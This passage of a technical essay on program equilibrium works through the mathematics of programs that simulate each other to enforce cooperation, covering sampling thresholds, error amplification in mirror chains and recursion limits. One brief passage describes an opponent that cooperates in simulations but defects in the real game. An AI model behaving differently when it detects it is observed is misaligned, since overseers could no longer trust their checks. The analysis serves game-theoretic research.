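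A sampler can apply the same limits to the defection rate in its sample, since w is then at least q/3 on average. The limits only cap cooperation, so the sampler can punish more often when it sees many defections. Suppose it runs the opponent 20 times and counts k defections, then punishes with probability k/60 if k is four or less and with certainty if k is five or more. This rule deters every defection rate and always punishes a constant defector. It punishes a 95% cooperator in 1.9% of games, close to the minimum of 1.67%. This seems clearly better than either a plain threshold or a fixed low punishment share, at least in the standard game.

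Margins are easier to exploit in repeated games than in program games. If a repeated-game strategy tolerates four defections in the last 20 rounds, an opponent can defect in every fifth round and never trigger punishment, which earns it 3.2 per round. An opponent in a program game can't space out its defections, because the sampler supplies independent random numbers for each run. It can only choose a defection rate, and some samples will contain too many defections. Its gain with 20 runs is therefore 0.04 rather than 0.2.

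### A trust game in which one run is not enough

In the standard game, a single run is enough to deter defection, because the opponent loses three times as much from a punishment as it gains from a defection. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the punishment is weaker. Player 1 receives 3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends the money, it doubles to 6, and player 2 can be fair and return 4 or be greedy and return nothing.

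| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Greed gains player 2 an extra 4 if the money arrives, but when player 1 keeps the money, a fair player 2 loses only 2. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program n times and sends the money only if every run is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, it averages

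(1−q)ⁿ(2 + 4q).

With one run, player 2's average is 2 + 2q − 4q². It peaks at 2.25 when q = 1/4, compared with 2 for always being fair. Player 1 then averages exactly 3, so it gains nothing from the arrangement. With two runs, player 2's average is 2 − 6q² + 4q³, which falls as soon as q rises above zero. Being greedy a quarter of the time would now earn it 1.69. The second run roughly doubles the chance of catching a rare greedy move, which is just enough to offset a gain that is twice the loss.

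Player 2 can submit a program that is always fair. It never simulates player 1's program, so player 1 can run it twice without starting an endless chain of simulations. Cooper and colleagues show that their grounded programs, which choose how deep to simulate at random, can sustain this outcome when the players share a public sequence of random numbers, but not when each player has only its own.

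The two-run rule has no tolerance for accidents. If player 2 means to be fair but slips 5% of the time, player 1 wrongly keeps the money in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of games. With ten runs, this rises to 40%. Unlike in the standard game, player 1 also loses by punishing, because sending money to a player who is fair 95% of the time brings back 3.8 on average, while keeping it brings only 3. Player 1 averages 3.72 and player 2 averages 1.99 with two runs, compared with 3.48 and 1.32 with ten.

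Most of the 9.75% is unavoidable if the rule is to deter greed completely. Let w now be the probability that player 1 keeps the money. Player 2 gets (1−w)(2+4q), which is at most 2 only if w is at least 2q/(1+2q), or 9.1% at q = 0.05. The simple two-run rule is therefore close to the best possible, and ten runs add a lot of mistaken retaliation for no benefit.

### Sending whenever it pays

Player 1 might object to keeping the money when sending it is worth more. If player 2 is fair with probability p, sending returns 4p on average, which is at least 3 whenever p is at least 3/4. A program could therefore estimate p and send the money if the estimate is 3/4 or higher. With 20 runs, it would tolerate up to five greedy ones and would wrongly keep the money in 0.03% of games against an opponent that slips 5% of the time.

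Player 2 can exploit this threshold just as the opponent exploits a margin in the standard game. With unlimited runs, player 2 would be fair exactly 3/4 of the time. Both players would then average 3, which is what player 1 would get by sending nothing. With 20 runs, being fair only 3/4 of the time would give player 2 an average of just 1.85. It does best by being greedy about 14% of the time, which gives it an average of 2.43 and player 1 an average of 3.42.

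Player 1's best rule depends on which opponents it expects to meet. Suppose every player 2 slips at least 5% of the time, and some also add deliberate greed when it raises their payoff. The two-run rule gives player 1 a payoff of 3.72 against both kinds of opponent, because it deters any greed beyond the slips. The 20-run threshold gives 3.80 against opponents who only slip and 3.42 against those who exploit it. The two-run rule is better if more than about one opponent in five is an exploiter.

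The two-run rule works only because player 1's program commits to keeping the money in some games where sending it would be profitable. Kovařík and colleagues study the case without such a commitment. Their Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot, gaining $20,000 if it cooperates and losing the $100,000 if it defects. She can pay $2,000 to learn the robot's cooperation rate and then make whichever choice is best for her. Bob can therefore lower the rate from 100% to 100/120, or about 83%, and she will still lend. At that rate her expected gain from the loan is zero, so she can't recover the $2,000. Because Bob can exploit her threshold this way, the only equilibrium is for her not to lend, and he gains nothing either.

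This suggests that if running player 2's program costs anything, player 1 in the smaller trust game would do better to keep the money from the start than to use an accurate 3/4 threshold that player 2 exploits fully.

Kovařík and colleagues find that a graded response can help. They give Alice a partial-trust option that earns her $10,000 if the robot cooperates and loses her $25,000 if it defects. She prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88%. Below that rate she switches to partial trust, which is much worse for Bob, so he stops lowering the rate there. At 88%, Alice's average profit is about $5,900 rather than zero, before subtracting the cost of finding out what the robot will do. If that cost is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which both profit, though Bob still sometimes sends a robot that always defects.

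### How harshly to treat a 95% cooperator

The least punishment that makes a 5% defection rate unprofitable is 1.67% in the standard game and 9.1% in the trust game. These calculations don't show whether the sampler ought to punish such a program. In the 2026 interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that a small, harmless change to a program shouldn't destroy cooperation, but that it is unclear whether going from 100% to 95% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma counts as one. One could even ask whether the other program should then defect all the time. Oesterheld thought the answer probably depends a lot on the game, and that this is why papers on program equilibrium mostly leave this kind of robustness informal.

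Oesterheld was more specific about games with several ways to cooperate, where an opponent might choose one slightly biased in its own favor. One response is to stay somewhat cooperative but punish enough that the bias isn't worthwhile. In the standard game, a punishment share a little above 1/3 achieves this.

An author who knows that no program can get its slip rate below 5% could have the sampler ignore the first five percentage points of defection and punish with probability (q − 0.05)/3 above that. If the sampler estimates q from 100 runs, it would punish an honest 95% cooperator in about 0.3% of games. But if the author is wrong and some opponents can avoid slipping, those opponents can defect on purpose and gain up to 0.05 per game. The size of the allowance therefore depends on how often programs malfunction, which the sampler can't learn by counting one opponent's defections.

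## Calculation: how two mirroring programs amplify small errors

When both programs run each other's code, each one's move depends partly on simulations of its own retaliation. A defection that neither programmer intended can then be copied through many rounds of simulation before it reaches the real game.

Without errors, two grounded mirrors always cooperate, because each copy in the chain of simulations repeats the cooperation of the copy below it. Oesterheld described this to Filan as sampling "cooperate" and then applying a series of identity functions, which return whatever they receive. The chain can't correct errors, so if one run returns a defection by accident, the copies above it repeat the defection.

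### A slip at each simulated level

Let the slip rate η be the probability that a simulated run which would have returned cooperation returns defection instead. Slips are independent of each other and never turn defection into cooperation.

Let c be the probability that a mirror decides to cooperate with another mirror. It cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other mirror, which decides to cooperate with probability c and avoids a slip with probability 1−η. Therefore

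c = ε + (1−ε)(1−η)c,

and solving for c gives

c = ε / (ε + η − εη).

With a slip rate of 1%, two mirroring programs cooperate 92% of the time if ε is 0.1, 84% if it is 0.05 and 50% if it is 0.01. These figures leave out slips in the real run, which would lower the 84.0% to 83.2%.

The same formula follows from the length of the chain. A chain of k simulations ends in cooperation only if none of the k runs slips, which has probability (1−η)ᵏ. Averaging this over all chain lengths gives c. The ratio of defection to cooperation also has a simple form:

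(1−c)/c = η × (1−ε)/ε.

The right-hand side is the slip rate times the average number of simulations. With a slip rate of 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the average number of simulations is 19 and the product is 0.19, so the mirrors defect 0.19/1.19 = 16% of the time. They defect half the time when the chain contains one slip on average.

In the standard game, each player averages 1 + 2c, or 2.68 instead of 3 when c is 84%. The two real programs use separate random numbers, so their decisions are independent. Both cooperate in 70.6% of games, exactly one defects in 26.8%, and both defect in 2.5%.

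All of this retaliation is mistaken in the sense that neither author wanted to defect against a cooperative program. Measuring the opponent's cooperation rate more accurately wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the other mirror does cooperate only 84% of the time. It would fail an 85% standard, even though almost all of the shortfall comes from the two programs retaliating against each other's simulated retaliation.

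### When only one program slips

Suppose one mirror slips in 1% of its simulated runs and the other never does. Let a be the probability that the slip-prone mirror decides to cooperate, and b the same probability for the reliable one:

a = ε + (1−ε)b

b = ε + (1−ε)(1−η)a

For ε = 0.05, the solution is a = 91.5% and b = 91.1%. The reliable program defects in 8.9% of games, even though its own code works perfectly. The slip-prone program decides to defect in 8.5% of games because it copies the other program's retaliation. Both figures are a little over half of the 16% above because only every second simulation in the chain can slip.

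An opponent that defects at random without simulating anyone does much less damage. If it defects 1% of the time, a reliable mirror copies the defection with probability 0.95 and so defects in 0.95% of games. The chain of simulations stops at this opponent, so it never copies its own defections back from the mirror. The same 1% error rate leads to about nine times as much retaliation if the opponent is also a mirror.

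A third player does not change this. In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues analyze a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give everyone 1 or keep 2 for itself. Each mirror picks one of the other two players at random, runs its program and copies the result. Suppose player 1 switches to a program that defects with overall probability q. Players 2 and 3 then each defect with a probability x that satisfies

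x = (1−ε)/2 × q + (1−ε)/2 × x,

because each of them is equally likely to run player 1's program or the other mirror. The solution is x = q(1−ε)/(1+ε), or about 0.90q when ε is 0.05. Players 2 and 3 pass player 1's defections back and forth, but still defect less often than player 1 does. Player 1 gains q and loses 2x, so defecting doesn't pay as long as ε is at most 1/3.

If all three programs are mirrors and errors occur in their simulated runs, the two-player formula for c applies unchanged. The chain now moves among three programs, but it still ends only when one of them takes the ε branch.

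With slips, two mirrors also no longer form an equilibrium. When ε = 0.05 and the slip rate is 1%, each mirror's author averages 2.68. An author who switched to a program that always cooperates and never simulates would average 2.97, because the remaining mirror would retaliate only after a slip in its single simulation. But if one author switched, the other would do better to submit a program that always defects.

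### Choosing ε when runs can slip

A program that always defects averages 1 + 3ε against the mirror, so a small ε limits what the defector gains. The disadvantage of a small ε is a longer computation. If the programs can slip, it also gives errors more opportunities to enter the chain.

| ε | Average number of simulations | Cooperation with 0.1% slips | Cooperation with 1% slips | Each mirror's payoff with 1% slips | Constant defector's payoff |
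|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 91.0% | 50.3% | 2.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 98.1% | 84.0% | 2.68 | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 99.1% | 91.7% | 2.83 | 1.30 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 2.95 | 1.90 |

The best value depends on the opponents. Suppose a fraction x of them always defect, and the rest are mirrors that all use the same ε. A mirror's average payoff is then

(1−x)(1 + 2c) + x(1−ε).

With 1% slips, this is highest at ε = 0.42 if one opponent in ten always defects, and at ε = 0.13 if half do. A value as low as 0.05 is best only if about 85% of opponents always defect. This is because the mirror loses only 1 when it cooperates unconditionally with a constant defector, but each player loses 2 when cooperation between two mirrors breaks down.

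An author who expects mostly mirrors should therefore choose an ε much larger than the 0.05 in these examples, but below the deterrence limit of about 2/3. A small ε does little harm if slips are rare enough. With one slip in 1,000 runs, two mirrors with ε = 0.05 still cooperate 98% of the time.

### Forgiving some of the defections

Now suppose both mirrors answer an observed defection with defection only with probability s. Let d be the probability that such a program decides to defect. It does so if it runs the other program, gets a defection and doesn't forgive it. The defection may be the other program's decision or a slip, so

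d = (1−ε)s[d + (1−d)η],

which gives

d = (1−ε)sη / [1 − (1−ε)s(1−η)].

The following table uses ε = 0.05 and a slip rate of 1%.

| Punishment share | How often each mirror defects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% |
| 0.8 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.90% |
| 0.4 | 0.61% |

The first bit of forgiveness helps most. Forgiving one defection in ten eliminates almost two thirds of the retaliation, because a defection that starts deep in the chain passes through many copies before it reaches the real game, and each copy may forgive it.

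A punishment share of 1/2 still deters deliberate defection, since (1−ε)s is 0.475, above the required 1/3. Including slips, each deliberate defection raises the opponent's payoff by 1 and lowers it by 3 × 0.475 × 0.99 = 1.41 on average. Against this program, a constant defector averages 2.58 and an unconditional cooperator averages 2.99. Forgiveness also nearly restores the equilibrium, because the gain from replacing one of the two mirrors with an unconditional cooperator falls from 0.29 to less than 0.004.

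A result about noisy communication helps explain why forgiveness is effective. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, considers a binary signal that passes repeatedly through the same unreliable channel. Each pass turns a 0 into a 1 with probability a and a 1 into a 0 with probability b. After many passes, the signal is 0 with probability b/(a+b), whatever its initial value.

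In a chain of unforgiving mirrors, cooperation sometimes turns into defection but defection never turns back, so a long enough chain almost always ends in defection. With a punishment share of 1/2, each step turns defection into cooperation half the time and cooperation into defection with probability 0.005, since a slip has to occur and the program has to punish it. Even an endless chain would then defect only 0.005/0.505 = 0.99% of the time, so forgiving mirrors can use a very small ε without losing much cooperation.

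However, a constant defector now gets cooperation more than half the time. Forgiveness of this kind is equivalent to a larger ε, because the program could decide whether to forgive before it runs the opponent, and skip the run if it would cooperate either way. A mirror with ε = 0.05 and s = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with ε = 0.525 that punishes every defection it observes, but the second averages 0.9 simulations per game instead of 19. For programs that run their opponent once, forgiving defections therefore has no advantage over running the opponent less often.

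### Thresholds over several levels

A program that runs its opponent many times can forgive more selectively, by ignoring a few defections but punishing many. Two such programs need a limit on how deeply their simulations nest, such as a level number that drops by one with each nested run. Suppose the lowest level always decides to cooperate, and each higher level runs the level below 20 times and decides to cooperate if at least k runs return cooperation. At every level, a program that decides to cooperate defects by mistake 1% of the time.

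If one level cooperates at rate r, including its slips, the next level cooperates at rate

0.99 × P(at least k cooperations in 20 runs at rate r).

Requiring 19 cooperations makes the cooperation rate fall from 0.99 at the lowest level to 0.97, 0.89, 0.35 and, at the fifth level, practically zero. This happens even though the requirement allows 5% of the runs to end in defection and the slip rate is only 1%. With k = 16, the rate stays at 0.99 on every level.

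The first drop has little immediate effect. At a cooperation rate of 0.99, a sample of 20 contains two or more defections only 1.7% of the time. Together with the 1% slip rate, this makes the second level defect 2.7% of the time. The errors then grow because each level retaliates against defections by the level below, even when those defections were themselves retaliation. The third level's samples contain too many defections 9.9% of the time, and the fourth level's do about 65% of the time.

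Someone who simulated only the first two levels could easily miss this, because they would find cooperation rates of 99% and 97% and might conclude that the rule works. The number of runs needed grows quickly at higher levels. If every run does its own simulations, a program four levels above the lowest needs 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 = 168,420 runs.

### Why cooperation collapses

The outcome depends on the fixed points, which are cooperation rates that stay the same from one level to the next. With k = 16 there are three. One is zero, because a level that never cooperates leads the next level to defect as well. Another is just below 0.99, where nearly all samples pass and only the current level's slips matter. The third is about 0.863. Rates above it move toward the upper fixed point over successive levels, and rates below it move toward zero. For example, if the lowest level cooperated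 85% of the time, the next three rates would be 0.82, 0.71 and 0.28.

With k = 19 and 1% slips, zero is the only fixed point of the cooperation rate. Every positive rate leads to a lower one at the next level, so cooperation collapses even if the lowest level always cooperates.

To find the highest slip rate that a threshold can survive, let f(r) be the probability that a sample at rate r passes. A fixed point above zero requires (1−η)f(r) = r for some positive r, so f(r)/r must reach 1/(1−η) somewhere. For k = 19,

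f(r)/r = 20r¹⁸ − 19r¹⁹,

which has its maximum at r = 360/361, where it equals 1.00136. Cooperation can therefore last only if the slip rate is below 0.14%. The table gives this limit for other thresholds.

| Cooperations required in 20 runs | Highest slip rate that sustains cooperation | Long-run cooperation with 1% slips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 19 | 0.14% | 0% |
| 18 | 1.3% | 98.9% |
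| 17 | 3.5% | 99.0% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 99.0% |

Tolerating two defections is just enough to sustain cooperation at the estimated slip rate of 1%. If that estimate were too low and slips occurred in 1.5% of runs, cooperation would collapse under this rule too.

Using more runs can also prevent the collapse without lowering the threshold. If each level runs the level below 100 times and still requires 95% cooperation, the rate settles at about 0.989, because the typical sample contains only one defection and the rule tolerates five. But the total number of runs grows much faster with depth, and four levels of 100 runs each would take about 101 million.

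Engineers have studied a similar recurrence in circuits built from unreliable parts. In the 1950s, John von Neumann proposed computing a result three times and taking a majority vote. Sun proves that this can reduce errors only if the voting component fails less than one time in six, and extends the result to votes with more inputs. With 21 inputs, the limit is about 36% by Sun's formula. Samplers can't simply use majority votes, because a program that cooperated whenever its opponent cooperated in most runs would be easy to exploit. Requiring cooperation in, for example, 18 or 19 out of 20 runs makes exploitation harder, but can sustain cooperation only at much lower error rates.

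The fixed points also serve different purposes in the two settings. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes constructions in which each stable fixed point, together with the range of rates that lead to it, represents a logical state. A circuit needs more than one such state to store information. For two programs meant to cooperate, only the upper fixed point is desirable, because at the lower one both programs always defect.

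### Where slips could come from

A slip has to vary between runs, because a bug that always makes a program defect in the same situation is part of how the program behaves. Time limits are one likely source of slips. The program in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, for example, defects if its simulation takes too long. If a program like this has time for only 50 nested simulations and the chain ends with probability ε = 0.05 at each step, it times out in 0.95⁵¹ = 7.3% of games. Raising ε to 0.1 reduces this to 0.5%.

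Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a compiler could save time by recognizing two grounded mirrors and working out the result without running the chain. This would also remove the opportunities for accidental slips, but not defections that an author deliberately wrote into the code.

Cooper and colleagues mention that the programs in a program game could be prompts that language models interpret. A language model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, a setting at which it always picks the most likely next token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this variation to servers that process several users' requests together. The number of requests processed together can affect the order of the arithmetic, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally the token the model picks.

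*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates another cause, the reuse of earlier computations. The experiment used 80 tasks, each with several rounds of tool use, and processed one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Without reuse, repeated runs were identical in all ten configurations. With reuse, the outputs of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, differed from those of a full recomputation in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with 4-bit weights.

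These percentages are not slip rates, because two outputs can differ in wording and still lead to the same move. Small differences also have less time to build up in a single choice between cooperating and defecting than in a long task. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

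If errors in a mirror chain also go both ways, they do somewhat less damage. Suppose each simulated run returns the wrong move with probability η, whichever move was right. The cooperation rate is then

c = [ε + (1−ε)η] / [1 − (1−ε)(1−2η)].

For ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, this is 86% rather than 84%. For ε = 0.01, it is 67% rather than 50%, because accidental cooperation has more chances to cancel an earlier error in a long chain.

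Some programmers may add random defections on purpose. One motive is profit, as for the robot's owner in the trust game that Kovařík and colleagues analyze. In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan suggested that a player in a repeated game could also defect at random to test whether the opponent punishes defection. The player would otherwise play tit for tat, with some extra forgiveness in case others are running the same test.

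A mirror loses a lot from such experiments. Suppose its author makes it defect in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise cooperate, against a reliable mirror with the same ε of 0.05. The author's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.83. A program that never simulates and defects 1% of the time would lose only about 0.02 against the same opponent. If both mirrors experiment in this way, each defects 16.8% of the time, the same rate as if the defections were accidents that also occurred in the real run.

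## Proofs: taking many samples when both programs simulate each other

In the earlier calculations, a sampler needed 93 runs to tell a 95% cooperator from an 85% cooperator with at most a 5% chance of error either way. It can complete those runs if its opponent never simulates it in return. If both programs are samplers, each of the 93 runs can start 93 more, and the computation may never end.

### How fast the calls multiply

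Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs the other program n times. Each call starts n(1−ε) new calls on average, those calls start n²(1−ε)² between them, and so on. If n(1−ε) is above 1, the computation has a positive probability of never ending. If it is exactly 1, the computation ends with certainty but takes infinitely long on average. So ε must be at least 1 − 1/n for the computation to end with certainty.

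| Runs | Smallest possible ε | Constant defector's payoff in the standard game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just above 0 | just above 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.70 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.97 |

The payoffs assume that the sampler always defects when all its runs show defection, so they are the lowest it can impose. Always cooperating earns 3, so a sampler that makes more than three runs can't deter a constant defector. With 100 runs, it ignores the opponent in 99 games out of 100.

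Cooper and colleagues work out what happens if two programs ignore this limit and make two runs each with a small ε. Let f(t) be the probability that the simulations started by one program nest at most t levels deep. Then f(0) = ε, and

f(t) = ε + (1−ε) f(t−1)²,

because both runs have to end within t−1 levels. If f(t−1) is at most ε/(1−ε), the right-hand side is at most ε + ε²/(1−ε), which is again ε/(1−ε). The probability of ever halting therefore can't exceed ε/(1−ε) for any ε below 1/2. For ε = 0.05 this is 5.3%, barely more than the 5% chance that the program runs nothing at all. Both programs halt in only about 0.3% of games.

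The limit applies to the average number of runs, so a program can sometimes run its opponent a second time. For example, a program with ε = 0.05 could run its opponent once, run it again only if the first run ends in defection, and defect only if both runs do. When two such programs meet and 1% of simulated runs slip, each call starts about 0.96 new calls on average, so the chain still ends. Each program then decides to defect in about 0.01% of games, compared with 16% for two grounded mirrors. But an opponent that never simulates and defects 17.5% of the time gains 0.09 per game against this program, because two defections in a row are rare. Against an opponent that simulates and often defects, the second runs can push the average number of new calls per call above 1 again.

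These limits don't apply when only one program simulates the other, so that program can still run its opponent thousands of times. When both simulate, there is a serious risk of endless recursion. For this reason, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on programs that search for proofs about each other.

The nested samplers in the previous section avoided endless recursion with a level number that dropped by one at each run. This is unsafe against a strategic opponent, which might read the level and cooperate in simulations but defect in the real game. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, hide the level from their programs for this reason.

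### Drawing a time step

Cooper and colleagues' solution encodes the level in the random numbers. Each program receives an endless random string and uses it to draw a time step, as if it were partway through a repeated game. It then runs the other programs only at earlier steps.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a program's string begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.48, 0.03, 0.71. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It counts the numbers before the first one below ε. There are three, so it is on step 4.
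2. It deletes those three numbers and runs every program, including itself, on the rest of the string. The string now begins with 0.03, so programs of the same kind are on step 1 and choose an action without simulating anyone.
3. It deletes only the first two numbers and runs every program again. The string begins 0.48, 0.03, which puts them on step 2, and they simulate step 1 themselves.
4. It deletes only the first number, which puts them on step 3.
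5. It applies its policy, a rule for turning the whole history of simulated moves into an action.

Every call goes to an earlier step than the one before, so the simulations must end. A simulated program can't determine how many later steps there are, or whether it is in a simulation. Programs with different values of ε still halt against each other, so their authors don't have to choose the same value.

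The number of calls still grows quickly. If two programs use this method with the same ε, a program with T earlier steps starts 3ᵀ − 1 calls in total. When T is 19, the average for ε = 0.05, that is more than a billion calls. Nearly all of them are duplicates, because two programs and 19 different strings make only 38 distinct runs. Cooper and colleagues prove that a program that stores and reuses its results has a finite average running time.

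A program can now observe many moves by an opponent that simulates it back, but it observes them at different steps and on overlapping parts of one string, which can badly distort the sample. The opponent in the earlier example reads its first random number and defects if that number is below 0.1. When a time-step program with ε = 0.05 simulates step 1, the string always begins with a number below 0.05, so the opponent always defects at that step. A policy that punishes any earlier defection therefore punishes this opponent in 95% of games, even though it cooperates 90% of the time. If the opponent read the thousandth number instead, the same policy would punish it in 66% of games. A policy that copies only the most recent simulated move would punish the opponent in 9.5% of games, whichever number it read.

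### Telling agreed greed from cheating

Seeing several steps helps most when the players have agreed that one will sometimes choose the more selfish action. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a milder version of the earlier trust game. A greedy player 2 now returns 2 of the 6 instead of nothing, and a charitable one returns 4.

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is charitable |
|---|---|---|
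| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

The players could agree that player 1 always sends the money and player 2 is greedy about half the time, which gives each player about 3. A program that samples only one of player 2's moves can't enforce this agreement. If it keeps the money whenever that move is greedy, it punishes player 2 in nearly half of all games for following the agreement. If it ignores greedy moves, player 2 can be greedy every time.

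Time steps let the players agree on when player 2 will be greedy. Player 2's program is charitable on odd steps and greedy on even ones. Player 1's program checks the most recent simulated step and keeps the money only if player 2 was greedy on an odd step. With ε = 0.05, player 1 averages 3.03 and player 2 averages 2.97. If player 2's program were greedy on every step, player 1 would keep the money in 49% of games, and player 2 would average only 2.05. Cooper and colleagues prove that the agreement is an equilibrium when ε is small enough.

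The schedule itself can cause mistaken retaliation. Suppose player 2's author is told only that the program should be greedy half the time, and has it flip a coin on each step. The program is greedy at almost exactly the rate the players agreed, but in 24% of games player 1's program detects greed on an odd step and keeps the money, which lowers player 2's average to 2.27.

### Several samples at each step

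A program needs several independent samples of the same step to judge the rate rather than the schedule. In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that takes these samples. The first number in the string determines the time step, so the program can put a simulated opponent on any earlier step by choosing a first number in the right range. It then splits the rest of its string into k separate strings, assigning numbers to them in rotation, and uses a different string for each run. The k runs therefore share no random numbers, and the computation still ends because every run is on an earlier step than the program itself.

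Time steps guarantee that the computation ends, but it may take a long time. Storing results no longer saves much work, because each run has its own string. If each program samples its opponent 20 times on every earlier step, a program on step 5 starts 21⁴ − 1 = 194,480 calls. If programs also draw their steps as before, with probability ε of stopping at each number, the average number of calls is finite only when ε is above 20/21.

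The sketch takes k samples only for steps below some chosen step and one sample for each later step. It also lets authors choose how likely each step is, so they could make high steps rare, but they can't safely rule them out. As Cooper and colleagues note when discussing random strings of limited length, a program on the highest possible step could defect without risk, because no other program could be simulating it there. If 10% of games put a program on the highest step, it could defect in all of those games and gain an average of 0.1 per game in the standard game.

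The paper doesn't prove that the sketched programs work. The authors hope that an opponent that deviates only on late steps does so rarely enough that the others can deter it with whatever action hurts it most. They conjecture that, roughly, equilibria of a simpler game carry over to the programs. In that game, each player draws a time step, sees k independent samples of the others' behavior on each early step and fewer on each late one, and then acts.

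### Excusing justified punishment

The sketched program also checks whether each simulated defection was a justified punishment. It works out which simulations the program prescribed for the opponent would have run on the same random string, runs them, and feeds the results to that prescribed program. If the prescribed program then chooses the same action as the simulated opponent, the defection was justified.

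Such a check could prevent the collapse that strict thresholds caused in the previous section, where each level retaliated against the retaliation of the level below. Suppose each level again slips 1% of the time and tolerates one defection in 20 runs, but now counts only unjustified defections. When a level defects because it found too many slips below it, the level above doesn't count that defection, so only new slips matter. The chance of two or more slips in 20 runs is at most 1.7%, and cooperation stays at about 97% on every level above the lowest.

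This calculation assumes that the same random string always produces the same slips. A slip caused by a time limit or a busy server may not happen again when the program repeats the simulation. If it doesn't, the repeated simulation shows cooperation, and an opponent that defected for a good reason appears to have defected without one. A program could avoid this by storing the original results instead of repeating the runs, but only if it has access to the simulations its simulated opponent ran.

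The check also depends on knowing the opponent's prescribed program. If the opponent's author chose a slightly smaller tolerance margin, the opponent will sometimes punish when the prescribed program would not, and the check will classify those punishments as unjustified. This could easily happen when authors write their programs independently.

### When many samples count as one

An opponent can make all of its simulated moves depend on the same random number. Cooper and colleagues describe a program that finds the first number below ε in its string, defects if the next number is below q, and otherwise cooperates. A time-step program never deletes numbers beyond the first one below ε, so every run in its tree of simulations uses the same deciding number. The simulated runs therefore all defect with probability q and all cooperate otherwise.

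Looking at more steps gives the sampler no more information than a single run would, whereas 20 independent runs would have a 64% chance of showing at least one defection by a program that defects 5% of the time. A single run is enough to deter defection in the standard game, but player 1 needed two independent runs in the trust game from the earlier section on deterrence.

Shared random numbers also make tolerance margins useless. Suppose the opponent cooperates with 95% probability, and the sampler runs it 20 times and tolerates up to four defections. If the runs are independent, the sampler punishes in 0.26% of games. If one random number decides every run, the sampler sees either 20 defections or none, and punishes in 5% of games. This can happen by accident, for example if the sampler gives every run the same random seed.

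Partial dependence between runs also makes the estimate much less accurate. If each pair of runs has correlation ρ, n runs estimate the opponent's rate only as accurately as n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent runs would. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 runs are about as accurate as nine independent ones, and no number of runs is more accurate than ten independent ones.

The sketched program deals the string into separate parts, which defeats this trick on early steps. But an opponent can instead cooperate on all early steps and defect from some later step onward. If it defects with total probability q, a program with the same ε has only a (1−ε)q probability of reaching a step from which it can see the defection. Otherwise, its simulations show only cooperation, no matter how many samples it takes. Cooper and colleagues use deviations of this form to prove limits on what any simulation-based program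 can enforce without shared random numbers.

### Programs that disagree about who defected

With three players, a program can punish the wrong player. In the game described earlier, players 2 and 3 can each gain 5 by defecting, and player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. Suppose each of the three programs makes at most one run and ε is 0.05. Player 1's program runs either player 2's or player 3's program, with equal probability, and punishes that player if the program defects. Player 3's program runs player 2's program and copies its action.

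If player 2 defects with probability q, player 1 punishes player 2 with probability 0.475q and player 3 with probability 0.475 × 0.95q = 0.451q. Almost half of player 1's punishments fall on player 3, which defected only in response to player 2. These mistaken punishments also give player 2 money, which nearly offsets its losses from the correct ones. Player 2 loses 0.07q on average from player 1's actions and 2.85q from player 3's defections, far less than the 5q it gains.

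Player 1 can't fix this by running player 2's program more often. Cooper and colleagues show that to deter player 2, the probability of running player 2's program must exceed the probability of running player 3's by at least 2/3. Deterring player 3 requires the reverse, so no choice of probabilities deters both. A time-step program avoids the problem by running both programs and checking the history to see which defected first.

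In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan wondered whether a program that sees another defect might be unable to tell punishment from aggression if the two programs had simulated different things. Oesterheld doubted that this is a problem within a simulation. The simulated punisher runs on the simulating program's own random numbers, so the defection it is punishing appears one level further down.

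The real programs can act differently because each has simulated a different history. Suppose two of them simulate a third player, Alice. One program punishes her because she defects in its simulation, while the other cooperates because everyone cooperates in its simulation. If Alice defects in each simulation independently with probability 5%, exactly one of the two programs punishes her in 9.5% of games.

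This matters a lot if a lone punisher achieves nothing. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates divide gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who is the only one to defect gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. Any pirate can hire a lawyer instead. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does.

Suppose pirate 1 uses the trick with the shared deciding number and defects in three quarters of games. Each of the other two detects this with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so in 56% of games. In 33% of games, pirate 1 defects when at most one of them has hired a lawyer, and it gets 14. Pirate 1 averages 10.75 if they respond this way and 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both averages are higher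 than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

### Punishing private randomness

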